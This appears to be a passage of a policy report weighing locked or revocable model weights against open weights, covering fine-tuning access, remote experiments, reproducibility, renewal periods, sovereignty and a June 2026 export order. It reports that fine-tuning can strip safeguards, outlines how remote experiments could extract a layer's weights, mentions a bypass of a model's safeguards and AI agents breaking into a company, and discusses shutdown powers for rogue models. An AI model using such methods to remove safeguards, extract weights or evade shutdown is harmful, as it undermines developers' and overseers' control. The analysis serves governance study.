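| Study internal activity | No | Only if the approved software reports it | Yes |
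| Test safeguards by retraining | Within the developer's rules | Yes, unless the software screens the data | Yes, if it allows training |
| Pass on the altered model | No | Can pass on the add-on, which needs the locked model | Can pass on the instructions for the experiment |

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model, within the limits of the developer's interface. A law firm may not mind those limits if it only wants documents in its house style. These services also allow some safety research. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning defeats safeguards were done through them, without access to the weights. But the developer can see and reject the examples, and it may not want to help with a study that will embarrass it.

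#### Small add-on weights

The usual method of training add-on weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose a layer of a model multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the add-on has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Approved software could train A and B inside the protected area and give them to the recipient, who could keep them in readable form but use them only with the locked model.

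Locked models can still support some serious research. O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains add-ons in several layers of a model. The add-ons change the internal activity that harmful text produces until it no longer resembles the original, while leaving the activity for harmless text mostly unchanged. A recipient could train such add-ons on a locked model if the approved software gave the training procedure access to internal activity.

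More ambitious developers may need to change the whole model. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters first tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning on commercial models. The models got better at the intended tasks but worse at others. The company now takes an open-weight model, continues its general training on company data, and then puts it through several more stages of training.

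Another company, C3 AI, had trouble getting models to write code for its proprietary software, which does not appear in public training data. When a model could only look up the relevant information, it passed 11% of the company's tests. Agents and tools raised this to about 60% for leading models, but each response took around two minutes. Lorica concludes that the models had the information but had not learned how the software worked.

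These are companies' accounts of their own projects, and the problems at Thomson Reuters may have come from how it used LoRA. A key holder could also allow full retraining inside protected hardware, although this takes several times as much memory as running the model. The recipient would then have a new set of locked weights, which raises the question of who controls them.

#### Experiments on someone else's machines

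The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service for academic research, lets scientists experiment on large models that they do not have to run themselves. An experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes code that specifies which internal values to read or change, using software called NNsight.
2. NNsight converts the code into a list of operations instead of running it, and sends the list to NDIF.
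3. NDIF performs the operations while it runs the model.
4. The researcher receives the values that the code marked for saving.

Researchers can calculate gradients, update weights and run training loops in this way. Many researchers can also share one copy of a model, which makes the service cheaper.

For some laboratories, this would be more useful than a file of weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers about the internal workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of general knowledge, even though much better open models were available. The researchers suspect this was partly because large models are expensive and technically difficult to run. A model with 530 billion weights, for example, needs about a terabyte of graphics memory.

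A European pilot described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) had encouraging results. It gave 16 researchers from seven countries free access to a similar service for about six weeks. The largest model, a version of Llama trained on R1's answers, used five of the service's eight graphics processors. Participants often used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the answer. They rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but they also had interruptions and slow downloads.

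Both services host open-weight models, so they do not have to keep the weights secret, which would be difficult on a platform this flexible. In the "truth" experiment, the researchers set three of the inputs to a layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. If someone instead set one input to 1 and all the others to 0, the layer's output would be one column of the table. Repeating this for all 14,336 inputs would reveal every weight in the layer.

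A key holder could limit how much data researchers download, but honest experiments can produce a lot of data. The largest model in the European pilot has about 141 gigabytes of weights at the usual precision. Recording the main internal activity in all 80 layers for a 1,000-token text takes about 1.3 gigabytes, so 110 such texts would produce more data than the weights. NNsight would reduce downloads by letting researchers do much of their analysis on the server and download only a summary. But they would need to decide what to summarise before seeing the data, and in exploratory research they often don't know that yet.

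### New software and derived models

Experiments often require changes to the software that runs a model. When Heithoff and colleagues moved part of their service to another university, they had to replace the system for packaging programs and adapt code for Nvidia processors to run on AMD ones, which they could do without asking DeepSeek or Meta. Under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, each modified version of the protected software would need fresh approval before it got a key, so a team that changed its software every day would spend much of its time waiting.

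The key holder could avoid this by approving one general program that accepts experiments as data, as NDIF does. The program's measurement would stay the same whatever experiment a researcher sent. But if the program could return any internal value, approving it would in effect approve a way to export the weights, which Siddique warns against in the Agentic AI Foundation article. If the program blocked suspicious requests, researchers could run only experiments that its designers had anticipated.

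Derived models are harder to deal with. Cisco notes that companies fine-tune, compress and merge models without properly documenting how each new version relates to its parent. The Manifest's public tests include lineage checks for derived models, so a compatible system could track these relationships. But knowing a model's lineage does not settle who may run, copy or switch off a new version.

A manifest identifies the exact weights, so a fully retrained model would need a new manifest, and whoever signed it as the builder would decide which software could decrypt the model. The original developer could hardly give a recipient this power without conditions, because the recipient could fine-tune the model for a single step and then approve software that exported the almost identical weights. The developer would therefore have to keep some control over every full derivative, including one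 that a recipient had spent a year improving.

Add-on weights are a better compromise because the recipient can own the add-on while the developer controls the original, but the recipient could not use the add-on after losing access to the original. The recipient is much better off starting with an open model. Pogorelec mentions companies that fine-tune open models on their own data. Such a company could use the Manifest, as the builder, to protect its version on other people's machines.

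Open weights do not always come with full legal permission. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises companies to check that a model's licence allows them to fine-tune it and distribute the result. A company that misreads the licence may be sued, but its copy of the model will still work in the meantime.

### Repeating a published result

Scientists need to repeat experiments even if they don't want to change the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a hosted model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton University, warned that nobody could then reproduce the results of about a hundred academic papers that had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI said they could apply to keep using Codex, so only people whom OpenAI accepted could still repeat the results.

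Developers sometimes have good reasons to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. But after the withdrawal, outsiders could no longer repeat tests on that version or investigate why it flattered users. OpenAI could still study it, while everyone else had to rely on records they had already made.

A permanent file of weights avoids this problem if researchers also record the software and settings they used. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that identical GLM weights showed a 15-point difference in behaviour between two API providers because the providers used different filters. Someone who had saved only the weights could not have explained the difference.

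A sealed copy that never expires preserves the weights and the software together, and attestation can document both. For repeating an experiment exactly on the same machine, such a copy could be better than a weights file with incomplete notes. The main risk is that the machine will break, since the recipient cannot move the model to another one without approval. A second laboratory would also need its own sealed copy, and the developer might no longer sell them.

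Scientists also check results by varying an experiment, as well as by repeating it exactly. A sceptic may suspect that an effect comes from the wording of the prompts, the precision of the weights or an error in the software. Rewording the prompts is easy on a sealed copy, but the lock may prevent the changes needed to test the other two explanations. Anyone who doubts the results in *Deep Ignorance* can test them by changing whatever they like in the published models.

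Researchers can rely least on a revocable copy. If the key holder renews permission once a year and a paper takes 18 months to go from experiment to publication, the researchers will need at least one renewal before readers can check the result. Permission could also lapse for reasons unrelated to the research. The Manifest's key service checks for revoked hardware certificates, so a newly discovered flaw in a chip could force a laboratory to buy another machine.

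Advance promises would reduce this risk. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want AI companies to commit to clear conditions for granting and withdrawing each type of access, and suggest looking for ways to reduce the burden on people who lose it. A developer could, for example, promise to keep any version used in a published paper available to researchers for ten years. This would be much better than three days' notice, though some scientific disputes last longer.

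### Experiments that remove safeguards

The freedom to modify a model also allows people to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this slow and expensive. A key holder who let recipients fine-tune a locked model however they liked would therefore be letting them make it harmful. Some successful attacks used developers' own fine-tuning services, so even limited permission to fine-tune can be enough to remove safeguards.

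The lock would still keep the harmful version on approved machines, so the recipient couldn't publish it for thousands of people to download, as is possible with an open-weight model. This is valuable protection against harms that grow with the number of users, such as forged sexual images, but it helps much less if a single recipient could use the model to cause a disaster.

Who imposed a restriction can also affect whether removing it is harmful. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, an analysis by Stanford HAI and DigiChina found that people can often remove political censorship from downloaded Chinese models fairly easily, although deeper biases may remain. The same techniques can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. A lock that prevented one change would usually prevent the other, unless the key holder agreed to let users remove the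 censorship, which a company under pressure from its government might refuse to do.

Data filtering could ease this conflict. If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, researchers could modify it freely with less risk, and the developer would have less reason to lock it. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

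Their models were also small, and filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. It is also unclear whether developers can remove knowledge of how to attack computers without losing knowledge of how to defend them. Filtering therefore weakens the case for locks mainly where dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from useful knowledge.

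### Vetting people and experiments

A key holder could instead permit risky changes only to researchers it trusts. Kembery and Reed propose that companies assess each type of access separately for each group of users. For example, a government safety institute might receive the weights, while trusted researchers could fine-tune the model through an API and the public could only chat with it. This is more sensible than a single rule for everyone, but someone has to decide whom to trust. When Kembery and Reed wrote, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for choosing them.

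Heithoff and colleagues received 29 applications for 16 places and considered applicants' expertise, their need for computing power and whether they worked in Europe. They were rationing scarce hardware, and the applicants they rejected could still download the same models and use them elsewhere. A person refused access by a key holder would not have that option.

A study of safeguards can look exactly like an attack on them, which makes it hard to vet the experiment rather than the person, even though that seems fairer. *Deep Ignorance* had to train its models on text related to biological weapons, which a screening system should block. Nobody could check all 300 million tokens by hand, since that is roughly 225 million words and would take one person about 15,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An automatic filter would be much faster but would make mistakes. The paper's own list of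 terms flagged about one in twelve ordinary training documents, many of them harmless, so a reviewer who relied on a similar list would delay a lot of legitimate biology research.

A key holder would therefore probably have to vet the people and then trust them with the details. That could work well for a small number of dangerous experiments. An approved laboratory could use protected hardware to retrain a model to do harm, measure how quickly its safeguards failed, and erase the result, with less risk that the harmful version would escape. A developer that refused to publish its weights might agree to this, and the lock would then allow outside research that could not otherwise happen. But this arrangement would do little for a student with an unusual idea and no institution to vouch for them, who can start work on an open model the same day.

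## Privacy, offline use and national control

Many organisations that want a model on their own machines have simpler needs than researchers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records may never want to retrain it or look inside it, so a lock that prevents both may barely affect the hospital. The hospital mainly wants to keep its records private, go on working when the internet connection fails, and know that the model will still run next month. A locked copy can protect the records very well and still stop working because a company or government abroad disables it.

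### Three meanings of "sovereignty"

Companies and governments often describe what they want from local AI as "sovereignty", but they use the word for at least three kinds of control:

- **Control over data** means deciding who can read the questions, documents and answers.
- **Control over daily operation** means deciding who may use the machine, and when to update, restart or repair it.
- **Control over continuity** means that nobody else can stop the model from working.

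An organisation can control its data without being sure it can keep using a model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a hospital in Munich runs a locked model on its own premises with its own staff, but the model needs permission from California every month. The hospital controls its data and most of the daily operation, but it could lose the use of the model if permission were refused. If a company instead runs an open-weight model on a rented American server, nobody can take the weights away from it, but the US government might be able to make the server's owner hand over the company's data.

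AI sellers mostly use "sovereignty" to mean control over data. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026) promises Google's customers AI "without compromising on sovereignty" and total control over their data. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, uses the term to mean continued access to technology. He says a sovereign Europe need not make everything itself, but it must be able to use critical technology even during geopolitical conflicts.

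CNAS's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026) similarly distinguishes two powers of the US government. The "long arm" is the power to force an American company to produce data it holds abroad or to help with surveillance. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off the access or updates that a system needs. A locked local copy protects well against the long arm, because a developer cannot hand over records it never received. But it may not protect against the kill switch at all, since the government can order the developer to refuse the next renewal.

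The European Commission has proposed rules for services that handle public data, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. As Lawfare describes them, Level 1 requires an EU entity to host the data on servers in the EU, though that entity can be an American company's subsidiary. At Level 2, the provider must show that countries outside the EU can neither access the data nor switch the service off. At Level 3, no country outside the EU may control the provider. A locked American model in a European data centre could meet Level 1 fairly easily, but its provider would struggle with Level 2 if the model needed renewals from the United States. A European company that hosted an American open-weight model might satisfy all three levels, because it could keep the service running without the model's developer.

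### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google already sells locked copies of its Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's software in customers' own data centres. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software. The air-gapped version has no link to the internet or to Google.

For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in a Google-certified configuration. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, a Google technician has to visit to install the software. The models run in confidential virtual machines, which are trusted execution environments that protect a whole simulated computer. The customer can keep all its data on its own premises, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

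This arrangement gives the customer a lot of control over its data, but almost none over whether the service keeps running. The server has to exchange a regular signal, or "heartbeat", with Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running Gemini shut down until it returns. Other programs on the same type of system, however, can run for up to seven days without a connection in Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*.

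The platform also uploads some logs and performance measurements once the connection returns. A hospital would need to know exactly what those logs contain, because keeping prompts on site achieves little if the logs include copies of them. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* restricts the preview release of the connected version to evaluation and testing in certain countries, which rules out using it for patients for now.

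#### The Cirrascale appliance

In April 2026, the American cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, either connected or air-gapped. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the air-gapped version in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The machine is a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns it. The customer can keep it on its own premises or in a Cirrascale data centre. Driggers said it runs the full Gemini model. According to VentureBeat, customers can neither inspect nor extract the weights.

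The appliance offers strong privacy. Users' inputs disappear when a session ends unless the customer chooses to save them, and a machine with no outside connection cannot send them to Google. This is better than a contractual promise because the customer can check that no network cable is plugged in. A customer that leaves the machine in Cirrascale's data centre has less assurance, because it must trust Cirrascale's staff to keep the machine isolated.

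The customer also controls much of the daily operation. Administrators can give some users priority, divide capacity between departments and change how much text the model can process at once. Cirrascale offers several ways to pay, including a flat price for each machine. That probably suits an offline customer best, because billing by the token would require somebody to report the machine's usage.

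When Google releases a new version of Gemini, the customer can load it through a temporary private connection. If the customer never allows outside connections, Cirrascale can erase the old server and deliver one that contains the new model. Both methods keep the appliance off the public internet, but the customer still needs Google's cooperation to get a newer model. Someone with open weights could install the new version and keep the old one for comparison.

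### Power cuts, tampering and expired licences

An offline appliance protects the customer from a remote shutdown, but losing power can still erase the model. Driggers said that the model exists only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He did not tell VentureBeat how a customer restores it after an ordinary power cut.

The appliance might keep an encrypted copy on its drives and decrypt it into memory when it restarts. The hardware would allow this, since Google's connected server has six drives, with about 92 terabytes in total, for the protected virtual machines' data. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a design in which the key server sits on the customer's premises, so a machine could obtain its key without contacting the model's developer. The customer would then lose only the time it takes to restart after a power cut.

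If the appliance keeps no copy of the model, however, the customer would have to reload it through a private connection or wait for another server. The customer would then need Google's help after every power cut, even if the model had no renewal date. Backup power would reduce the risk, but staff also have to restart machines for repairs. A buyer who cares about continuity should ask to see the machine unplugged and restarted without a network cable.

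A system that keeps working after losing its connection may not recover from a restart while offline. On Google's connected platform, a machine that reboots while offline cannot rejoin its group until the connection returns, unless the customer has set a period during which offline restarts are allowed. The period is zero by default and can be at most seven days.

Tampering has more serious consequences. If someone breaks the appliance's security rules, it turns itself off, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This is sensible protection for the weights, but after a false alarm, a hospital with only one appliance would have no model until a replacement arrived. If the US government had banned exports in the meantime, the replacement might never arrive.

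Licences also end. Under Google Cloud's *Service Terms* for the air-gapped product, a customer whose subscription ends must stop using the software and delete all copies. Cirrascale may use different terms with its customers. If the machine has no built-in expiry date, this is only a legal duty, which a government in a serious crisis might ignore but a commercial hospital probably could not. Many open models instead use the Apache licence, which lasts indefinitely.

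### The renewal period works both ways

Other locked models, such as those under the Weight Custody Manifest, need regular renewal. The key holder of such a model has to choose a renewal period, *T*, and this one number determines both how long the recipient can work offline and how quickly the key holder can stop the model:

1. The recipient renews permission and then disconnects the machine. The model can run for at most *T* before it needs permission again.
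2. After a time *a*, the key holder decides to revoke the model. It cannot reach the disconnected machine, but it can refuse the next renewal.
3. The model keeps running for the rest of the period, which is *T* − *a*.
4. This delay is longest when the recipient renewed just before the decision, so that *a* is close to zero. The longest delay is therefore *T*.

The longest time a model can run offline is also the longest delay before a revocation takes effect. A ship that spends 90 days at sea without a connection needs a renewal period of at least 90 days, but anyone who steals its computer could then use the model for up to 90 days too.

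The key holder can send connected machines an immediate order to stop, but a recipient who expects the order can avoid it by unplugging the network cable. The key holder can prevent this evasion only by making the model stop when it loses contact. Google's heartbeat does this, and it is equivalent to a renewal period of 30 minutes.

Recipients can keep more time in reserve by renewing early. If each renewal lasts 30 days, a hospital that renews every night will always have at least 29 days left, while one that waits until the last day will sometimes have only a few hours. A recipient negotiating a contract should therefore ask how often it may renew, as well as how long each renewal lasts.

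### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, a government suddenly cut off access to leading models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners, on June 9. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on hardware such as chips.

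Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the order. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved them on June 26.

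Both models ran on hosted services, so no customer had a local copy. But the dates make it possible to work out what would have happened to a locked copy if the key holder had stopped all renewals for those 19 days. For an interruption of *L* days, the recipient would have been without the model for

*L* − (*T* − *a*) days,

or not at all if that number is zero or less. The averages in the table assume that recipients renew only when they have to and that the order falls at a random point in the renewal period.

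| Renewal period | Time without the model | Average | Runs throughout if last renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Almost exactly 19 days | 19 days | Never |
| 7 days | 12 to 19 days | 15.5 days | Never |
| 30 days | 0 to 19 days | 6 days | No more than 11 days before |
| 90 days | 0 to 19 days | 2 days | No more than 71 days before |
| 365 days | 0 to 19 days | Half a day | No more than 346 days before |

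A 30-day period with nightly renewal would have protected every recipient during the 19-day order, but nobody knew on June 12 how long the order would last. If it had lasted a year, every copy with a 30-day period would have stopped within a month. No finite renewal period protects against an order that lasts longer than the period itself. It is in effect a notice period, during which a recipient can look for another model without knowing whether it will need one.

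The calculation also leaves out the law. A European bank with American branches might have stopped using its copy on June 12, even if the copy still worked, to avoid breaking a US export rule. On the other hand, the key holder could have been more selective than Anthropic was. It would have known which organisation held each machine, so it might have kept renewing copies for some customers while refusing others. Some Americans would then have kept access, although the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Selective renewal would also have made it easier for the government to cut off a single country.

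#### The cost of a slow revocation

A long renewal period is dangerous if the government or the developer has a good reason to stop the model. The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same, and disagreed that such a narrow bypass justified a recall. If Anthropic was right, a 30-day delay in stopping local copies would have done little harm.

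But the next bypass might be much worse. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and a hosted service can switch all its users to a new filter at once. A disconnected copy would have kept the old filter until somebody updated it. A key holder could require the update at the next renewal, but with 30-day renewals some machines could still take a month to get it.

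Privacy and safety also conflict. Anthropic had required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. A hospital that ran the model offline would not have to share its data, but Anthropic would lose that information. So Anthropic might not want to offer a model like Fable 5 in a form as private as the Cirrascale appliance, even if the lock kept the weights perfectly secure.

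### Reactions in Europe and Canada

The European Commission objected to how the order treated allies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the new models raised real cybersecurity concerns, but that countries shared the problem and emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as further evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty. Earlier that month, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, had presented proposals that she said would ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

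Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed dependence more than he blamed Washington. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", he said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but he thought countries would be at fault if they did not learn from it and diversify. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, a former central banker, compared the risk with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

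European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. In statements collected by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not think Europe could compete with models like Fable 5 and wanted it to secure access through contracts linked to data centre investment and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

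A locked local copy fits Röttger's approach fairly well. A European government could write a long renewal period and nightly renewals into the contract, and would then have some protection even if the other side broke its word. But a local copy does not provide the diversity Carney wants. If a country's hospitals all ran the same locked model, they would be as exposed to a single decision as if they all used the same API, though they would have more notice.

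Open weights could make this much less serious. Sambi notes that Google Distributed Cloud can run both Gemini and open models. A hospital could use a locked model every day for its better answers and keep a weaker open-weight model, tested and ready, in case it lost access to the locked one. But this depends on someone continuing to publish good open-weight models, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to do so.

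#### A promise of access

Some Americans think that Europe's fear is exaggerated but that Washington should address it anyway. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) describes the June order as a hasty response to a reported bypass, issued when export controls were the only tool the administration had. Reiners argues that the administration could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without ordering the country's most profitable companies to shut off their services.

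He proposes that the United States guarantee its allies access to American AI. He argues that this would serve America's interest, because Europeans who fear a shutdown may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper to run. The US government accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed its controls on Nvidia's sales to China on the grounds that restricting them would only help the Chinese chip maker Huawei.

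Europe has not yet obtained such a guarantee. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain among allies, its senior digital official Roberto Viola made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request, but did not get it. At the June summit of the G7, a group of large democracies, American and European officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners reports that US controls on leading models have only tightened since. Besides the June order, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

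Reiners is probably right that a deliberate attack on European customers would badly hurt the United States too. But his account of the June order makes this less reassuring. If the government cut off its allies without meaning to coerce them, they have to worry about mistakes and sudden alarms as well as hostility. A later administration could also withdraw the guarantee. According to Lawfare, "no guarantee" puts American-owned AI beyond the US government's reach.

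A lock could make the promise somewhat harder to break. If the United States let developers issue one-year keys to allied hospitals and power companies, a new administration could refuse to renew the keys but could not easily cancel them before they expired. For a machine that can run offline, this would be worth more than a diplomatic assurance. But some copies could also run for a year after a dangerous flaw came to light, and the government that issued the June order might not want to accept that.

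### China's draft export controls

China is also considering limits on AI exports, but its proposal would treat hosted, locked and open models quite differently from how the US order does. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft would not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

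Under these rules, a foreign hospital could apparently keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API, or keep an open-weight model that its developer had already published. But a Chinese company would probably need a licence to install a locked copy of a restricted model at the hospital. Of the three options, the controls could block only the locked copy, which is supposed to give the hospital more independence than an API.

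The reason may be that a government can regulate a model hosted at home for as long as it runs there, but cannot directly control a machine abroad, however good the lock on the weights. A control on published weights would come too late, because people can keep their copies. The exemption therefore legally recognizes the permanence that advocates of open weights value.

China's draft export rules do not guarantee that Chinese companies will keep publishing models. The rules would simplify licensing for open-source exports, but the government would still decide whether to allow them. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A European government that relied on Chinese open weights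 could be confident about the models it had already downloaded, but not about getting future ones.

### Keys in the recipient's country

A government worried about foreign key holders might ask to hold the keys itself, but it would need to control the renewal policy as well as where the keys are stored. In NVIDIA's design, the key server can be in the customer's own building, but the model's developer uploads the keys and a policy that specifies when the server may release them. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* describes the developer as controlling the keys and the customer as controlling its inputs, outputs and usage data.

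A state could control the renewal of a locked model without being able to read its weights. Protected hardware could hold the decryption key and release it only to software the developer has approved, while the state decides whether each renewal goes ahead. The developer would keep its protection against copying and alteration. If an American order stopped the developer from cooperating, the state could keep renewing the model for its hospitals.

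The two could also share the decision. If renewal needs approval from *k* out of *n* key holders, stopping the model takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical case in which each holder has a 10% chance of refusing in a crisis, independently of the others.

| Who decides | Who can stop the model | Chance that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | 10% |
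| The recipient's state | The state | 10% |
| Both must approve | Either one | 19% |
| Either can approve | Both together | 1% |
| Two of three, including a neutral custodian | Any two | 2.8% |

"Joint control" can therefore greatly reduce the chance that the model stops or nearly double it. A state that agreed to a rule requiring both sides to approve would add a second way for the model to stop. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the parties act independently. An American custodian would have to obey the same order as an American developer, and their two refusals would stop the model under the two-of-three rule. The custodian would have to be in another country, preferably one that neither government could easily pressure.

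Renewal also depends on the companies that make the chips. Customers using Google's connected version must subscribe to an Intel service that helps verify the machine. NVIDIA's system compares evidence from each GPU with reference data, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells air-gapped customers to store that data in advance. A state with its own renewal server but no stored reference data might be able to approve a renewal but not complete it. Both chip makers are American, so the same export order could cover them.

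If the recipient's state can renew the model without the developer, the developer can no longer revoke it. The developer can withhold updates and technical support, and can ask the state to stop the model, but the state can refuse. For the developer, this is close to selling a sealed appliance that never expires. The risk of theft is also greater, because a national intelligence agency is much better equipped than a hospital to attack the protected hardware, and the state could give it as many machines and as much time as it liked.

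Revocation would still work inside the country, but the government would control it, rather than the people who use the model. The government could switch off a copy that a criminal had stolen, or one that belonged to a newspaper it disliked. A hospital might reasonably trust its own health ministry more than a foreign company, but an opposition party might prefer the foreign company, and would be better off still with open weights that neither the government nor the company could switch off.

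The two sides could agree in advance that the state will honour a recall for a serious safety problem but not for a trade dispute. The June order shows how hard that rule would be to apply. The US government cited national security, but its letter gave Anthropic no specific details, and Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A European official with the power to keep the model running would have had to decide that weekend whether to believe the government or the developer. The agreement could allow a suspension of a few days while the official asked for evidence, and the official would renew access if none arrived. Some hospitals would still lose the model for those few days, but a false alarm would not leave them without it for 19 days.

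## Whether open-weight advocates would accept locked weights, and on what terms

Open-weight advocates have said very little in public about locked, encrypted or revocable weights. Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Open Source Initiative and Mistral have all explained why they support open models, but none appears to have taken a position on a model that customers can run but not read. This section therefore infers their likely answers from their general positions and a few remarks on related subjects.

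### What advocates have said

Casper and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, come closest to answering the question directly. They say that split models, hardware locks and homomorphic encryption are not open-weight releases, and that they discuss these methods only as possible steps towards a full open release. They expect hardware locking to help safety in niche applications at best, and warn that smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised hardware. So they might accept a lock temporarily, but they doubt that it would be practical.

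Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made a closely related argument in an American television interview after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026. According to a Chinese-language report by the Beijing news site Qianlong (千龙网, *视频*, 2026), he said that work on sensitive private data must run entirely on a company's own machines, and that only open models make this possible. He cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model modified by Nvidia to defend itself as evidence that anyone can adapt an open model, combine it with others and host it.

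The first part of this argument does not rule out a lock, because a locked copy can also run entirely on the customer's machines, as Google's air-gapped Gemini does. The second part does, because Nvidia could not have modified a locked model and passed it on without the developer's permission. A company investigating a break-in also needs the model to analyse malicious code, and a filter that the company cannot remove might block this.

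According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Delangue also warned against a "kill switch" and stopped short of supporting a bipartisan bill on shutdown powers. The bill, described in Stan (2026), *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. It is about models that escape control, not customers' licences, so his response is weak evidence of how he would view locked weights. But someone who is wary of an emergency switch would probably also object to one that disables a model when a customer doesn't pay.

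Mozilla would probably reject revocable weights, because a revocable model is close to a rented one. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian praises a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, East African farmers who diagnose cassava plants on a phone with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and code. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this", he writes. However, the farmers could manage with a sealed model that never expired. Krikorian also evidently does not object to every control on sharing, since the broadcaster's licence is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them, although that control belongs to the people whose voices are in the data.

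The other organisations would probably object too:

- In Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the Initiative notes that many custom AI licences restrict how people may use a model, which it sees as in tension with the spirit of open source. A lock can enforce the same restrictions automatically.
- Mistral, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, presents open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty through international collaboration. Partners abroad would gain less from a model that Paris could switch off.
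- EleutherAI published the weights, data and code of its Pythia models so that researchers could study how models change with size. Sealed copies would defeat that purpose.
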